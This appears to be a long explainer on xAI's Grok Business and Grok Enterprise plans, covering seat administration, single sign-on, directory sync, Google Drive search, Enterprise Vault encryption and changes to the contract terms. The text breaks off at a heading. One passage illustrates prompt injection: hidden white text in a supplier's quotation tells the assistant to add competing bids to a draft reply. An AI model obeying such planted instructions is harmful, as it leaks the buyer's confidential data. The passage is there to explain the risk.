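# Grok Business and Grok Enterprise: xAI's plans for companies

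## What did xAI launch on 30 December 2025?

On 30 December 2025, xAI began selling Grok Business and Grok Enterprise, two subscription plans through which organisations buy its AI assistant, Grok, for their staff. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and the company released Grok that November as a chatbot, a program that writes answers to the questions and tasks users type. Grok runs on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it. xAI has always tied Grok closely to X, the social network formerly called Twitter, which Musk bought in 2022 and xAI took over in March 2025. People can use Grok on X, on Grok's website or in its phone apps.

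The company has since changed owner once and name twice. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought it on 2 February 2026, as Gerut (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*. In early May Musk announced that xAI would stop existing as a separate company and become SpaceXAI, according to Tesla North's *Elon Musk Merges xAI Into SpaceX to Create New ‘SpaceXAI’ Brand* (2026). The company's X account took that name on 6 July, in a post that Pulse 2.0 reproduced. On 4 October Musk agreed to change the name again, to SpaceXSI, after President Trump had pressed for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). By 10 October the account's name was "SpaceX Super Intelligence", as the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *SpaceXAI官方账号更名* (2026).

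### Grok at work before the launch

Before December 2025, employees could already use Grok if they bought it as private individuals. Shopifreaks' *xAI introduces Grok Business & Enterprise plans* says that xAI first sold Grok as part of X Premium Plus, the top subscription to X, and later as a separate subscription. The separate subscription, SuperGrok, cost $30 a month.

Companies with programmers could also use Grok through its API (application programming interface), which xAI opened in October 2024. An API lets one program send requests to another. An insurer's developers could, for example, write software that sends each incoming claim to Grok and files the summary Grok returns. The insurer would pay for the amount of text processed, and its developers would have to build an interface before other staff, such as accountants, could ask Grok questions.

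The December launch was the first time xAI sold a finished assistant for a company's whole staff, but businesses could already buy access to the raw model through its enterprise API. Shopifreaks's description of the launch as xAI's first entry into the enterprise market is only partly right. In *Why SpaceX acquired xAI*, an analysis for the research firm Sacra, Asplund counts SuperGrok subscriptions and the enterprise API as the two parts of xAI's AI business at the end of 2025.

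An employer may want a separate plan because it has little control over accounts that employees buy themselves. If forty people at a firm each buy SuperGrok, the firm reimburses forty card payments, $1,200 a month in total, and has no list of who holds an account. An analyst who resigns keeps the login and every conversation in it, including any client figures the analyst pasted in. The agreement on what xAI may do with those figures is between xAI and the analyst, not the employer.

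Forty seats on Grok Business cost the same $1,200. TechRadar's *Elon Musk goes all-in on SMBs with new Grok Enterprise and Business* gives both prices and describes the difference between the consumer and business versions as extra security and a promise not to train on what customers type. An employer who moved the forty over would therefore have got a single bill, control of the accounts and an agreement in the firm's own name at no extra cost. That makes Grok Business fairly easy to sell, at least to a firm that has already decided it wants Grok.

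### Grok Business

A seat lets one named person use the product at their employer's expense. xAI's documentation page *License & User Management*, last updated on 1 May 2026, calls this a "license". An administrator buys a pool of licences and assigns them to people. If someone leaves, the administrator takes back the licence and can reassign it. The former holder immediately loses access to the team's shared workspace but keeps a personal one.

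*Introducing Grok Business and Grok Enterprise* (2025), xAI's launch announcement, presents Grok Business as the plan for small and medium teams. Customers could set up a team and start paying without speaking to a salesperson. The $30 monthly price included team management, a single bill and usage statistics. Administrators handled all this in the xAI console, the company's account management website, where they could also invite people and set their permissions.

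xAI also promised "the highest rate limits on our strongest models". A rate limit is a cap on how many requests a user may send in a given time, and people who work with an assistant all day run into it sooner than casual users do. The announcement gives no figure for the limits and no names for the models. VentureBeat and TechRadar both list Grok 3, Grok 4 and Grok 4 Heavy. The last of these deserves some caution. Grok 4 Heavy was the high-performance version, for which xAI had charged individuals $300 a month when it came out in July 2025, and by May 2026 xAI's documentation listed "SuperGrok Heavy" as a separate type of business licence, for demanding work. Either the terms changed in those four months or the $30 seat never included full use of Heavy. A buyer at the launch would have done well to ask.

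Colleagues could share conversations through links. According to xAI, a link opens only for the people its author has shared it with. TestingCatalog's *ICYMI* instead says that each team has its own workspace and that sharing is limited to teammates with a licence. Both restrictions protect confidential conversations if a copied link reaches an outsider. The second also gives companies a reason to buy more licences, since colleagues without one cannot read what the others have shared.

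xAI gave the most space in its announcement to search in Google Drive, Google's online file storage. This was Grok's first connector for business customers. A connector, which xAI called an "App" at the launch, lets Grok search or act in another application. With the Drive connector, an employee who wants to check the late-delivery terms in a supplier's contract can ask Grok to search the company's files, instead of finding the contract and pasting its text into the chat.

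According to TestingCatalog, an administrator turns on the connection for the whole workspace through OAuth, a standard that lets one service give another limited access without sharing a password. The administrator can open it to everyone or to selected people. Grok then indexes the files, searches the index when someone asks a question, and checks for updates about every hour, so it may still give an old price from a price list that someone corrected ten minutes ago. Grok indexes only the first 128 MB of very large files, so a search will not find anything beyond that point. At launch, access was read-only, so Grok could find and quote documents but not edit them.

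xAI attached two guarantees to the Drive search. Grok would respect the permissions that already existed in Drive, so that a file closed to an employee there would stay closed in Grok. And every answer would carry citations, with links to the source documents and previews of the relevant passages.

The permission rule makes such a search usable in a company, because the finance director and a summer intern can ask the same question and should not get the same answer. But the rule is only as good as the permissions it copies. Many firms have an old folder of salaries or redundancy plans that somebody once opened to all staff, and which has stayed private mostly because nobody knew where to look. An assistant that searches everything a person may open will find it in seconds. Citations let a reader check quickly whether the quoted passage exists, but the reader still has to judge whether it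 supports the answer.

For bigger collections, xAI pointed customers to Projects, a part of Grok where a team can work from a large store of documents. Grok searches them using agentic search, in which it runs a query, reads the results, and decides what to look up next. The search relies on xAI's Collections API, an existing tool for developers who want Grok to work from stored documents. xAI's examples were analyzing a legal data room (a set of files that, for example, the two sides of a merger open to each other's lawyers) and building financial models.

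Drive was a sensible place to begin, since so many small companies keep their files there. But Google also sells a competing assistant, Gemini, and builds it into the same office suite. Techzine's *Is Grok enterprise ready?* counted the lack of such a suite among Grok's main weaknesses and doubted that companies already using Google's would see the need for another assistant.

### Grok Enterprise and Enterprise Vault

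Grok Enterprise included everything in Grok Business and added tools useful to larger companies. xAI did not publish a price. Techzine reported that customers would learn the price in talks with xAI, and TechRadar reported that it varied with the customer's use.

The first addition was custom single sign-on (SSO), which lets employees log in to Grok through their employer's existing identity system instead of with a separate Grok password. The employer's rules on passwords and second factors then apply to Grok too. If the security team locks an employee's account, that person can no longer log in to Grok.

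Grok Enterprise also included directory sync. Most large employers keep a central directory of staff, and SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) is a standard that lets that directory create, change and remove accounts in other products automatically, so employees have a Grok account from their first day until their last. On Grok Business an administrator had to do this by hand. That is manageable for fifteen people, but with fifteen thousand, somebody will forget, and security teams worry about accounts that stay open after their owners leave.

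xAI also listed "advanced audit and security controls", without describing them, followed by the words "and more". VentureBeat filled in two items. One was domain verification, by which a company proves that it owns the web address in its employees' email. The other was custom role-based access control, which lets it define its own roles and decide what the holders of each may do.

Enterprise Vault was an add-on that only Enterprise customers could buy, though xAI also called it a tier in the announcement. It stores and processes a customer's data apart from the system that other users share, and encrypts it with keys that the customer controls. xAI aimed it at its most security-conscious customers and called it "ultimate privacy".

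| | Grok Business | Grok Enterprise | Enterprise Vault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended customer | Small and medium teams | Large organisations | Enterprise customers with the strictest security needs |
| How to buy it | Self-serve, online | Through xAI's sales team | Through xAI's sales team, as an add-on to Grok Enterprise |
| Price at launch | $30 per seat per month | Unpublished | Unpublished |
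| Contents | Team management, consolidated billing, usage statistics, restricted sharing, Google Drive search, Projects | Everything in Grok Business, plus custom SSO, directory sync (SCIM), advanced audit and security controls | Dedicated data plane (separate servers and storage for the customer's data), application-level encryption, customer-managed encryption keys |

Techzine saw very little new in the plans, which it found much like the business versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. xAI said that all its tiers met SOC 2, an auditing standard for how service companies protect data, and complied with European Union and California privacy laws. Techzine dismissed this as a market requirement. The price per seat was close to what rivals charged.

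The trade press disagreed about Vault. Techzine and VentureBeat both said it set Grok apart, while Shopifreaks thought this sort of isolation had become standard in products for large companies. VentureBeat's own comparison tends to support Shopifreaks, because it likens Vault to encryption and storage options that OpenAI already offered. The difference it names is that xAI sold the isolation as a separate add-on. A company shopping for an assistant in January 2026 would therefore have found the expected features in Grok at about the expected price, but Grok was also in the news at the time for undressing real people in pictures on X.

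### "No training on it, ever"

The announcement's broadest promise is "Your data stays yours: no training on it, ever." Developers can use people's conversations to train the next version of a language model, which can then occasionally reproduce that material in answers to strangers. Removing the material after training is very hard, so an employer whose staff paste in unpublished accounts or patients' letters has good reason to rule out such training.

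xAI made the promise for business customers in general and did not reserve it for those who paid for Vault. As worded, it has no exceptions and no end date. Its subject is training, though, and a company's data can go astray in other ways. How long xAI keeps a conversation, and which of its employees may open one, are separate matters, for which a customer has to read the contract.

xAI closed with a list of improvements for "the coming months": connections to more company applications, advanced agents that a business could adapt to its own work, and better tools for sharing and collaboration. An agent, in this sense, is a version of the assistant that carries out a task of several steps on its own. None of the three had a date or a specification, so a customer could hardly have held the company to them. The connections did arrive. By June 2026 the business page of SpaceXAI listed connectors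 for Salesforce and HubSpot, which hold customer records, and for Slack and Notion, where teams keep their messages and notes. Grok could by then update records in connected applications as well as read them, which makes a mistake by the assistant, or by whoever set its permissions, a good deal more expensive than it was when Grok could only look things up in Drive.

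## How does a company run Grok for its staff?

An administrator normally sets those permissions in the xAI console. The console groups customers into teams, and each team gets its own invoice. According to xAI's *FAQ*, updated on 6 July 2026, everyone who signs up starts with a team of one, called a Personal Team. The owner of a small firm can rename that team and add colleagues to it. Whoever creates a team is its Admin. Colleagues can join as Admins or Members, but Members cannot change the billing details or the list of people.

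### Buying and revoking seats

The administrator starts by buying licences, which go into the team's pool immediately. To invite a colleague, the administrator enters an email address and picks a licence type. The colleague accepts through a link in the email, and the console automatically assigns the licence if the pool still holds one. If the pool is empty, the administrator has to buy another licence or take one back from someone.

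xAI ties these steps to two permissions. Billing Read-Write lets its holder buy and cancel licences. Team Read-Write lets its holder invite people and assign or revoke their seats. By June 2026 it also covered connectors, which an administrator must add before staff can use them, according to xAI's *Connector Management*. Usually only administrators hold either permission, but they can adjust this, so a firm could give the first to its bookkeeper and the second to its IT manager.

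When a company revokes a seat, the licence returns to its pool, and the company keeps paying for it until someone with the billing permission cancels it. If three people leave and nobody cancels their licences, the company spends $90 a month on unused seats. Cancelling can take a few days, and the company may not get a refund.

The personal workspace is a bigger problem because employees keep it when they leave. If an analyst pasted a client's figures into it, those conversations are still there after the analyst resigns, and xAI's instructions for revoking a licence include no step for clearing them. An employer that bought Grok Business to keep control of its data therefore has to tell staff which workspace to use and rely on them to comply.

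Administrators can also limit sharing within the team. On 28 June 2026, xAI added a section to its documentation on team-wide controls for sharing conversations, projects and skills (saved instructions that Grok can reuse), according to *xAI Docs* (2026), Tech Dev Notes' log of documentation changes.

### The models in a $30 seat

For $30, buyers almost certainly did not get the Grok 4 Heavy that VentureBeat, TestingCatalog and TechRadar had listed at the launch.

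When buying business licences, the administrator chooses between SuperGrok, which xAI describes as standard business access, and SuperGrok Heavy, which it describes as an upgrade. Subscriptions for individuals have the same two names. TechRadar's *xAI debuts powerful Grok 4 AI model* reported that the individual SuperGrok subscription covered Grok 4, but that Grok 4 Heavy required the more expensive SuperGrok Heavy. The programmer Simon Willison recorded the same split, with yearly prices of $300 and $3,000 respectively.

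The prices also make it hard to believe that a $30 seat included Heavy, because anyone could then have set up a team of one and got Heavy for a tenth of what individuals paid. In June 2026, SpaceXAI's business page listed Grok 4.3 and the image and voice tools for the $30 plan, but no Heavy model.

The seat most likely came with Grok 3 and Grok 4, and the press had listed everything a business could buy across both types of licence. This is less certain for the first months, because the licence instructions date from May. A firm can mix the two types and buy Heavy only for the few people whose work needs it.

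### Organisations and single sign-on

One administrator can run one team by hand. In a company with a dozen departments, each department may have its own team, administrator and invoice, and nobody can see all the teams together. For such companies, Grok Enterprise adds a level above the team, called an organisation. xAI's *Organization Management*, updated on 10 October 2026, after the company was renamed SpaceXSI, still reserves organisations for Enterprise customers. By late November, however, xAI's *Pricing* listed SSO and directory sync among the features for teams.

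The company links its organisation to its email domain. Anyone who then signs up or logs in with an address at that domain joins the organisation, along with any team they create. Administrators see these people and teams on one dashboard, with some usage figures for each team. The dashboard should also show accounts that employees opened on their own with a work address, once they next log in, but it will not show accounts opened with a private address.

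The administrator then connects the company's identity provider, the service that already checks staff passwords, such as Okta or Microsoft's Azure AD. The console gives instructions for each provider, and the administrator saves and tests the settings. Once SSO is activated, everyone in the organisation must use it at their next login. If an employee logs in with a work email address, Grok sends them to the employer's login page. A contractor with an address outside the domain still logs in the ordinary way, so the employer's password rules do not apply.

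Grok users can link an X account as a second way of signing in. Compulsory SSO ought to stop staff from signing in through X, but xAI describes the redirect to SSO only for people who log in by email, so administrators should test the X login as well.

### Directory sync

SSO controls whether someone can log in, and directory sync controls what that person can use afterwards. Setting up the sync through SCIM takes five steps:

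1. The administrator connects the company's staff directory to the console and creates groups in the directory, for example one for engineers and one for finance staff.
2. In the console, the administrator creates roles and drags them into an order of priority. A role called Member always stays at the bottom, for people without a group.
3. The administrator matches each directory group to a role.
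4. The administrator decides what each role brings: which teams its holders join, what permissions they have and which licence they get.
5. The console shows a preview of the result. The administrator checks it and activates the sync.

The order of priority matters when somebody belongs to two groups. Suppose that Marta moves from engineering to finance in March. The IT department adds her to the finance group and forgets to take her out of the engineering group. The company's Engineer role puts people in the engineering team with a SuperGrok Heavy licence. Its Finance role puts them in the finance team with a standard licence and the permission to buy seats. Under xAI's rule the higher role takes precedence, and the administrator happens to have put Engineer on top. Marta therefore keeps her old workspace and an expensive licence she no longer needs, and she cannot open the finance workspace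 or buy the seats her new manager wants. (This assumes that a person holds only one role at a time, which is the natural reading of the instructions, though they do not rule out that a lower role could add rights where the two don't clash.)

The administrator could drag Finance above Engineer. That would help Marta, but it would also change access for everyone else who is in both groups, such as an engineer who looks after the accounting software. Taking Marta out of the engineering group is safer because it affects only her.

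When Marta leaves the firm in September, the IT department closes her account in the directory. She can no longer log in through the employer's page, and the SCIM sync removes her access to Grok without anyone opening the console, which is most of what an employer wants from SCIM.

According to xAI, a user's API keys stay with the team when an administrator removes that user. An API key is a secret code that a program uses to identify itself to Grok, so keeping the keys is useful if, for example, a nightly report depends on one. But if Marta copied a key to her own laptop, it probably still works, and her former employer pays for whatever she does with it until someone deletes the key.

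Before the last step, xAI warns administrators that "SCIM is very disruptive", because people may lose access they had or gain access they did not have. Activation makes the directory the default source of everyone's rights, replacing any arrangements administrators have made by hand. Someone who was invited individually and is in none of the new groups drops to the Member role. xAI advises customers to tell staff beforehand and to check the preview carefully. I would check the people who gain access first, because someone who can suddenly read the board's conversations may not report it, whereas someone who loses a workspace will soon complain.

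### Searching Google Drive

xAI's *Google Drive Integration with Grok* describes two ways a company could connect Google Drive at launch. An administrator could connect the shared files once for the whole team by giving the company's Google domain and signing in with a Google account. Grok then indexed the files that account could open. Employees could also connect their own Drive to search their private files.

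After that, Grok searched Drive without being told to when an employee asked, for example, what the staff handbook allows on remote work. It drew on several files if necessary, and could also find files by name, folder, owner or modification date.

Grok's hourly check of Google Drive for changes covered permissions as well as contents. If Grok checks at 10:00 and a manager closes a folder to most of the staff at 10:05, Grok may treat the folder as open until 11:00. A careful administrator would have allowed for this delay. xAI did promise that it always enforced permissions, but that would be strictly true only if Grok also checked with Google at every question. For SharePoint, Microsoft's file store for companies, xAI does promise in *SharePoint* that Grok checks the user's access on every request.

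Few contracts come near the 128 MB limit, but the connector also reads Outlook mailbox archives, which can run to gigabytes. Grok would index about the first 6% of a 2 GB archive. If an employee asks whether a customer ever complained and Grok finds nothing, the complaint may well be in the part it didn't index.

At launch, the Google Drive connector used an index and could only read files. By May 2026, according to xAI's *Google Drive*, it read files live and could also change them if the user allowed it.

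### Projects and the Collections API

Searches in Projects rely on the Collections API, which xAI released eight days before the business plans, according to its announcement, *Grok Collections API* (2025).

xAI's *Collections* describes a collection as a group of uploaded files with a shared index. The software extracts the text, including from scanned pages, and preserves the layout so that a number in a table stays in its row and column. It then divides the text into chunks and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that places passages with similar meanings close together. According to xAI, developers can have the software put the document's title in front of every chunk, which helps identify the contract that a chunk such as "the fee is 4%" came from.

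Suppose lawyers for a buyer have 3,000 leases to review and want to know which ones let the landlord end the lease if the tenant's company changes hands. A keyword search for "sale" would miss leases that say "change of control" or "transfer of shares". A search by meaning can find all three wordings. xAI says Grok can then search again by itself, for example to find the definition of "control" in another document, and combine the results.

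The method works less well for finding documents that lack something. If the lawyers ask which leases have no such clause, there is no passage to find, so Grok would have to go through all 3,000. Lawyers who need a complete list should check it another way.

xAI limited developers to 100,000 files and 100 GB in total, with each file no larger than 100 MB. A customer who stored 100,000 files could therefore average only 1 MB per file, which is small for a scanned contract. Developers paid $2.50 per 1,000 searches, but xAI mentioned no such charge for employees who use Projects through a seat.

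### Files that too many people can open

An up-to-date permission check does not protect a forgotten salary folder that all staff are allowed to open. At launch, administrators could not set rules to exclude particular files or folders. They could only choose who used the connector and which account connected it.

Other products gave administrators more control. Atlassian, which makes software for planning and documenting work, lets them choose which shared drives its Rovo assistant indexes. xAI recommends connecting SharePoint through a special account that can open only selected sites. The same approach should have worked for the shared files in Google Drive, since Grok indexed only what the connecting account could open.

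Even so, a narrow account only keeps the salary folder out of Grok's shared index. Anyone who could open the folder in Drive still can until its owner restricts access there. A sensible administrator would first switch on the connector for two or three trusted people and have them ask for confidential information, such as what the head of sales earns or who is on the redundancy list. Any confidential files that turn up need to be restricted in Drive before the rest of the staff get access.

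## What does Enterprise Vault isolate, and what does it leave exposed?

Enterprise Vault is meant to protect a company's data from outsiders, such as other Grok customers, thieves and xAI staff who might look at it out of curiosity. Permissions in Drive and in the xAI console control what the company's employees can see of each other's work.

### Shared and separate systems

xAI illustrated its launch announcement with a diagram in which a user asks Grok for the company's financial forecast. The request can take two routes. Without Vault, Grok uses "the shared consumer stack", the same system that serves private users. With Vault, it stores and fetches the data in a data plane that belongs to that customer alone.

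Ordinary seats on both Grok Business and Grok Enterprise therefore ran on shared systems. VentureBeat's launch coverage, however, said that xAI presented both tiers as isolated and that this seemed technically accurate. The only isolation it described was Vault's, which it called "physical and logical isolation". Physical isolation means separate machines, while logical isolation means software keeps customers apart on the same machines. xAI promised only a "dedicated" data plane, and a separate database on shared hardware might satisfy that.

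Customers on a shared system cannot normally read each other's chats. SpaceXSI (2026) says in the data processing addendum, effective 22 September 2026, that it encrypts each customer's stored content with a separate key, which only its machines handle and no employee can obtain. If xAI already did this at the launch, a $30 seat included a fair amount of protection. Vault would then appeal mainly to companies that do not want to rely on xAI's software and staff working as they should.

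### The three components

The first component, the dedicated data plane, limits the damage from programming mistakes. If an update to Grok broke the check on which company a saved chat belongs to, a lawyer searching a shared database for old chats about a merger might find a rival firm's chats. A Vault customer's database holds only that customer's chats, and searches by other customers should never reach it.

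xAI promised separate storage and access but did not mention the servers that run the model. These contain the most expensive chips in the system, and a private set would stand idle whenever the customer's staff were asleep. Sharing them would be much cheaper, so a buyer should not assume that Vault includes its own.

The second component is application-level encryption. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* explains that a company can encrypt data at the storage layer or the application layer. At the storage layer, the storage system encrypts data when saving it and decrypts it for any program with permission to read it. For example, SpaceXSI's *Trust & Security* says the company keeps customer archives in Amazon's S3 storage service, which encrypts them with keys that Amazon manages. Storage-layer encryption protects the data if a disk is stolen, but an administrator with access to the storage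 can still read the files.

With application-layer encryption, Grok's own software would encrypt a chat before sending it to the database. An administrator who opened the database would see only ciphertext (unreadable encrypted text) and would also need the key to read the chat.

With customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK), the third component, the customer controls that key. xAI said it would encrypt Vault data "with your keys, under your control", but did not explain how.

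### How a customer's key protects a chat

Cloud companies usually do this through envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the chat and the customer's key encrypts the data key. xAI has not confirmed that Vault works this way, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all use the method.

The customer's key stays in a key management service, which encrypts and decrypts small pieces of data on request without releasing the key. Google's service accepts at most 64 KiB at a time, which is too little for most scanned contracts but plenty for a data key, typically 32 bytes long. One customer key can protect many data keys, so each chat can have its own data key.

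Suppose a finance director asks Grok for the forecast in xAI's diagram. With envelope encryption, the chat would go through these steps:

1. **Writing:** Grok's server generates a random data key and encrypts the chat with it. It sends the data key to the company's key management service, which encrypts it with the company's key and sends it back. The server stores the encrypted chat together with the encrypted data key and discards the unencrypted one.
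2. **Reading:** The next morning the director reopens the chat. The server sends the encrypted data key to the key management service, which checks that the server still has permission and decrypts the key. The server uses it to decrypt the chat and displays the forecast.
3. **Withdrawing the key:** On Friday the company stops using Grok and disables its key. If anyone opens the chat now, the key management service refuses to decrypt the data key. The server still has the encrypted chat but cannot read it. The same is true of any backup encrypted in this way.

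The third step may not take effect immediately, because servers often keep data keys in memory for a while to avoid requesting them again. According to Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys*, Anthropic can no longer decrypt a customer's data within about an hour of the customer disabling the key. Microsoft describes a similar delay for Azure Databricks, a data analysis service. With a delay of an hour, a company that suspects a break-in and disables its key at 14:00 might have to wait until 15:00 before all its chats are unreadable. xAI's announcement gives no figure for Vault.

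Withdrawing the key also has no effect on data that the provider never encrypted with it. At Anthropic, the customer's key protects only data written after the key takes effect. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Customer-managed encryption keys* also excluded caches, audit logs and data kept for less than 24 hours. A company that adds Vault after a year on Grok Enterprise should ask whether its key will cover that year's chats. If the finance director has copied the forecast into an email, that copy stays readable too.

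The customer also takes on the risk of losing the key, because Anthropic cannot recover the data if the customer deletes it. An administrator tidying the company's cloud account could destroy years of work by deleting a key that nobody seems to use.

### Which threats Vault stops

If Vault uses envelope encryption and works as announced, it should help much more with some threats than with others:

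| Threat | Does Vault help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a disk | Slightly | The data on the disk is unreadable without the keys, but SpaceXSI also encrypts ordinary customers' data |
| A bug shows one customer's chats to another | Yes | The customer's database contains nobody else's chats |
| An employee of the provider gets curious | Partly | Staff who can open only the database see ciphertext, but staff who control the servers may be able to read chats |
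| A court orders the provider to hand over chats | Partly | The provider can decrypt them until the customer withdraws the key |
| A thief takes over an employee's account | No | The servers decrypt chats for whoever is logged in |
| A document contains a hidden malicious instruction | No | Grok has to read the document in unencrypted form |
| Grok gives a harmful answer | No | Encryption does not affect what the model writes |

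Grok can show the director an old chat only if its servers can decrypt it, so "under your control" does not mean that the provider can never read the chats. OpenAI's similar feature requires customers to let it encrypt and decrypt with their key, although the key itself never enters OpenAI's systems. The customer can withdraw that permission at any time, but until then it has to trust the provider not to misuse that access.

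Customers may at least be able to see when the provider uses the key. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* says that the customer's own cloud logs record every operation Anthropic performs with it. But such a log would probably not expose a careful snoop, because the entry for decrypting a data key may look the same whether the customer's finance director or one of the provider's engineers opened the chat. SpaceXSI's addendum limits access to staff who need it for their work and promises alerts about unusual access, but SpaceXSI runs both controls itself.

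In its *Terms of Service* (2026), SpaceXSI promises customers advance notice of a compulsory disclosure, such as one ordered by a court, where the law allows it, and a chance to challenge it. A Vault customer could respond by disabling its key, which would leave SpaceXSI with ciphertext. But disabling the key to defeat a valid order could get the customer into serious legal trouble, and the court could also demand the chats directly from the customer. If the law forbids SpaceXSI to give notice, the customer may not know there is a reason to act.

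Hidden instructions are a more everyday danger. Language models receive their instructions and the documents they work on as one stream of text, and they sometimes obey a command in a document, a problem called prompt injection. For example, a supplier could send a quotation with white text on a white background that tells the assistant to look up competing bids and include them in a draft reply. A buyer who asks Grok to answer the supplier might send the draft without noticing the extra figures. Vault would not prevent this, because Grok would be using data that the buyer is allowed to see.

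Limiting which files and applications Grok can reach would help more than Vault, as would having a person check anything before it leaves the company. That check would also help with wrong or offensive answers, since SpaceXSI's terms make the customer responsible for judging Grok's output before relying on it. Single sign-on with a second factor is a better defence than Vault against stolen accounts.

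### Why Grok has to read unencrypted text

A language model turns words into numbers and does calculations with them to predict what should come next. Encrypted text looks random, so the model couldn't use it. The server therefore normally decrypts a question and any documents before the model answers.

While the model is working, the text is unencrypted in the server's memory. Someone with enough control over the server could copy it from there, even if the disks and network connections are encrypted. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this.

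Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, offers Model Vault Encrypted, a product still in beta and unrelated to xAI's Vault. According to Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted*, it runs the language model in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the computer whose memory the hardware encrypts. The customer's question stays encrypted until it enters that environment, where Cohere says neither its own staff nor the cloud provider can read it.

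The model also needs graphics chips, which do most of the calculations. Cohere's *Encryption & Key Management* says that these chips run in a confidential mode and that their connection to the main processor is encrypted. This slows the model a little, mainly because the system has to encrypt data moving between the chips and the processor.

Customers can check the arrangement through remote attestation. The hardware produces a signed record of the software it is running, and the customer's program compares that record with the approved version. If they differ, the program does not send the question. Attestation proves which software is running, but someone still has to examine that software to confirm that it keeps no secret copies.

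Confidential computing would make it much harder for a provider's employee to read a chat. Cohere also says it would have no readable prompts or answers to give a court, because it does not retain them. An attacker might still infer secrets from tiny differences in timing or tamper physically with the hardware. The operator can also see when requests arrive and how large they are. If a company's legal team suddenly sends hundreds of long requests at midnight, an observer might guess that a deal is close.

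xAI did not list confidential computing among Vault's components. The components it did list resemble Cohere's cheaper-sounding "Standard Vault", a dedicated deployment that encrypts data in storage and on the network but not in memory, with customer-managed keys added.

### What rivals offer

By late 2026, companies could control their encryption keys without Vault. OpenAI lets ChatGPT Enterprise and API customers use keys from Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud, and API customers can also use Oracle's. Features still in testing do not work with this option.

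Anthropic offers eligible organisations customer-managed keys on its developer platform and on Claude Enterprise, where the keys cover chats, projects and files. A customer cannot remove or replace a key after attaching it, so a company should first try the feature with unimportant data.

Google Cloud supports customer-managed keys in several products and also accepts keys that customers supply themselves for file storage and virtual machines. These products store data and run software, so a company that wants the Gemini assistant would need to check its key options separately. Microsoft uses its own keys by default for Foundry Tools, a set of AI services for developers, but lets customers use theirs instead.

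These features control who can decrypt stored data, but they do not by themselves give a customer separate servers. Vault's dedicated data plane is therefore a better reason to choose it than its keys are. Cohere also offers comparable isolation, and the value of Vault's isolation depends on how much of the system xAI separates.

Companies with their own developers can also use Grok through other cloud providers. According to Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Website*, Grok 4.6 became available through Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft Foundry in August 2026. A bank that already uses one of these clouds could run Grok there under its existing security arrangements, but as with xAI's own API, it would get the model without the finished assistant.

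### What a buyer would still have to ask

Vault's public description is short, so a company would need to ask SpaceXSI several questions before buying it:

- **Is Vault still for sale?** In June 2026, SpaceXAI still advertised "Enterprise Vault" and listed its three components under the Enterprise plan. By 25 November, xAI's *Pricing* offered Enterprise customers "dedicated infrastructure" and a choice of where their data is kept, but mentioned neither Vault nor customer-managed keys. The company may have renamed Vault, or it may now sell something different.
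- **Where is the key?** A key in the customer's own cloud account lets the customer cut off access without SpaceXSI's help. If the key is in SpaceXSI's account, the customer depends on SpaceXSI to carry out the withdrawal. The buyer should also ask how long the servers keep data keys in memory.
- **Are the model servers shared?** If they are, the buyer should ask how SpaceXSI separates customers' requests and whether any text remains in memory after an answer.
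- **Which products and data does Vault cover?** xAI described Vault as a way to use grok.com and did not mention the API or coding tools. This matters because Grok Build, then the company's own coding assistant, sent entire code repositories to a company-controlled storage bucket, as Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reported. A buyer should also ask about the search index that Grok makes from connected files, since an index can contain much of the original text.
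- **What does the company log?** SpaceXSI keeps records of access to data for 365 days but gives business customers an audit trail of only 90 days. A customer who suspects in June that somebody read a chat in January would therefore need SpaceXSI's help. SpaceXSI may also monitor use for breaches of its terms, so the buyer should ask whether copies of suspicious chats leave the isolated system.
- **Who has tested Vault?** SpaceXSI hires outside specialists at least once a year to try to break into its main application. The buyer should ask whether they also test Vault, and whether the company's security audit covers it.

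Choosing where data is kept does not isolate it, because two customers can share a server in Texas. Location guarantees can also have gaps. SpaceXSI's *Security* says that the API's US-only endpoint, which costs 10% more, does not guarantee the location of uploaded files, document collections or tools that run on the company's servers.

A buyer should get the answers in writing. SpaceXSI guarantees in its terms that its services will broadly work as its documentation describes, and that documentation includes documents it gives to a customer. But xAI's guide for Enterprise administrators covers single sign-on and directory sync and doesn't mention Vault. Without a written description of Vault, a customer might find it hard to prove that SpaceXSI had delivered less than it promised.

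## What does the contract promise about customer data, and has the company kept to it?

Most Grok Business customers accept the company's standard enterprise terms when they pay, without negotiating a contract. The company has rewritten those terms at least three times since the launch on 30 December. The latest known version from before the launch, which SpaceXSI still publishes, is dated 9 June 2025 and was probably in force on launch day. New versions followed on 12 May and 27 October 2026, and ConductAtlas, an automated tracker of company policies, lists another from 14 August.

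Under the 2025 terms, xAI could change the terms at any time, though it had to try to give 30 days' notice of important changes. Customers accepted the new version by continuing to use Grok. Order forms that both sides had agreed in writing were exempt, but online purchases were not. A firm that bought forty seats online in January 2026 has therefore probably accepted a newer version without signing anything. Large customers may have different terms, since xAI's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* is a separate contract that both sides sign.

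| | 9 June 2025 | 12 May 2026 | 27 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on customers' content | No | No | No, "subject to" disclosures and user settings |
| De-identified data | Company may use it for its business purposes | Any lawful purpose, except under zero data retention (ZDR) | Same as May, but the data must be irreversibly anonymous |
| Deletion | Within 30 days, with three exceptions | Within 30 days, with wider exceptions for safety and security | Same as May, plus other periods that the company announces or the customer selects |
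| ZDR | No clause | Deletion within an hour | Deletion within an hour |
| Monitoring | No general clause | Company may monitor accounts and close them immediately | Company may monitor use and block prompts or answers without notice |
| Suspension for late payment | After 30 days | After 30 days | After 15 days |
| Suspension for misuse | Immediate | Immediate | Usually after two business days to fix the problem |
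| Termination by the company without a reason | Only if no order is in force | At any time | On 30 days' notice |
| Refund after such a termination | Does not arise | None | Unused part of the fee |
| Usual limit on damages | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |

### The training promise

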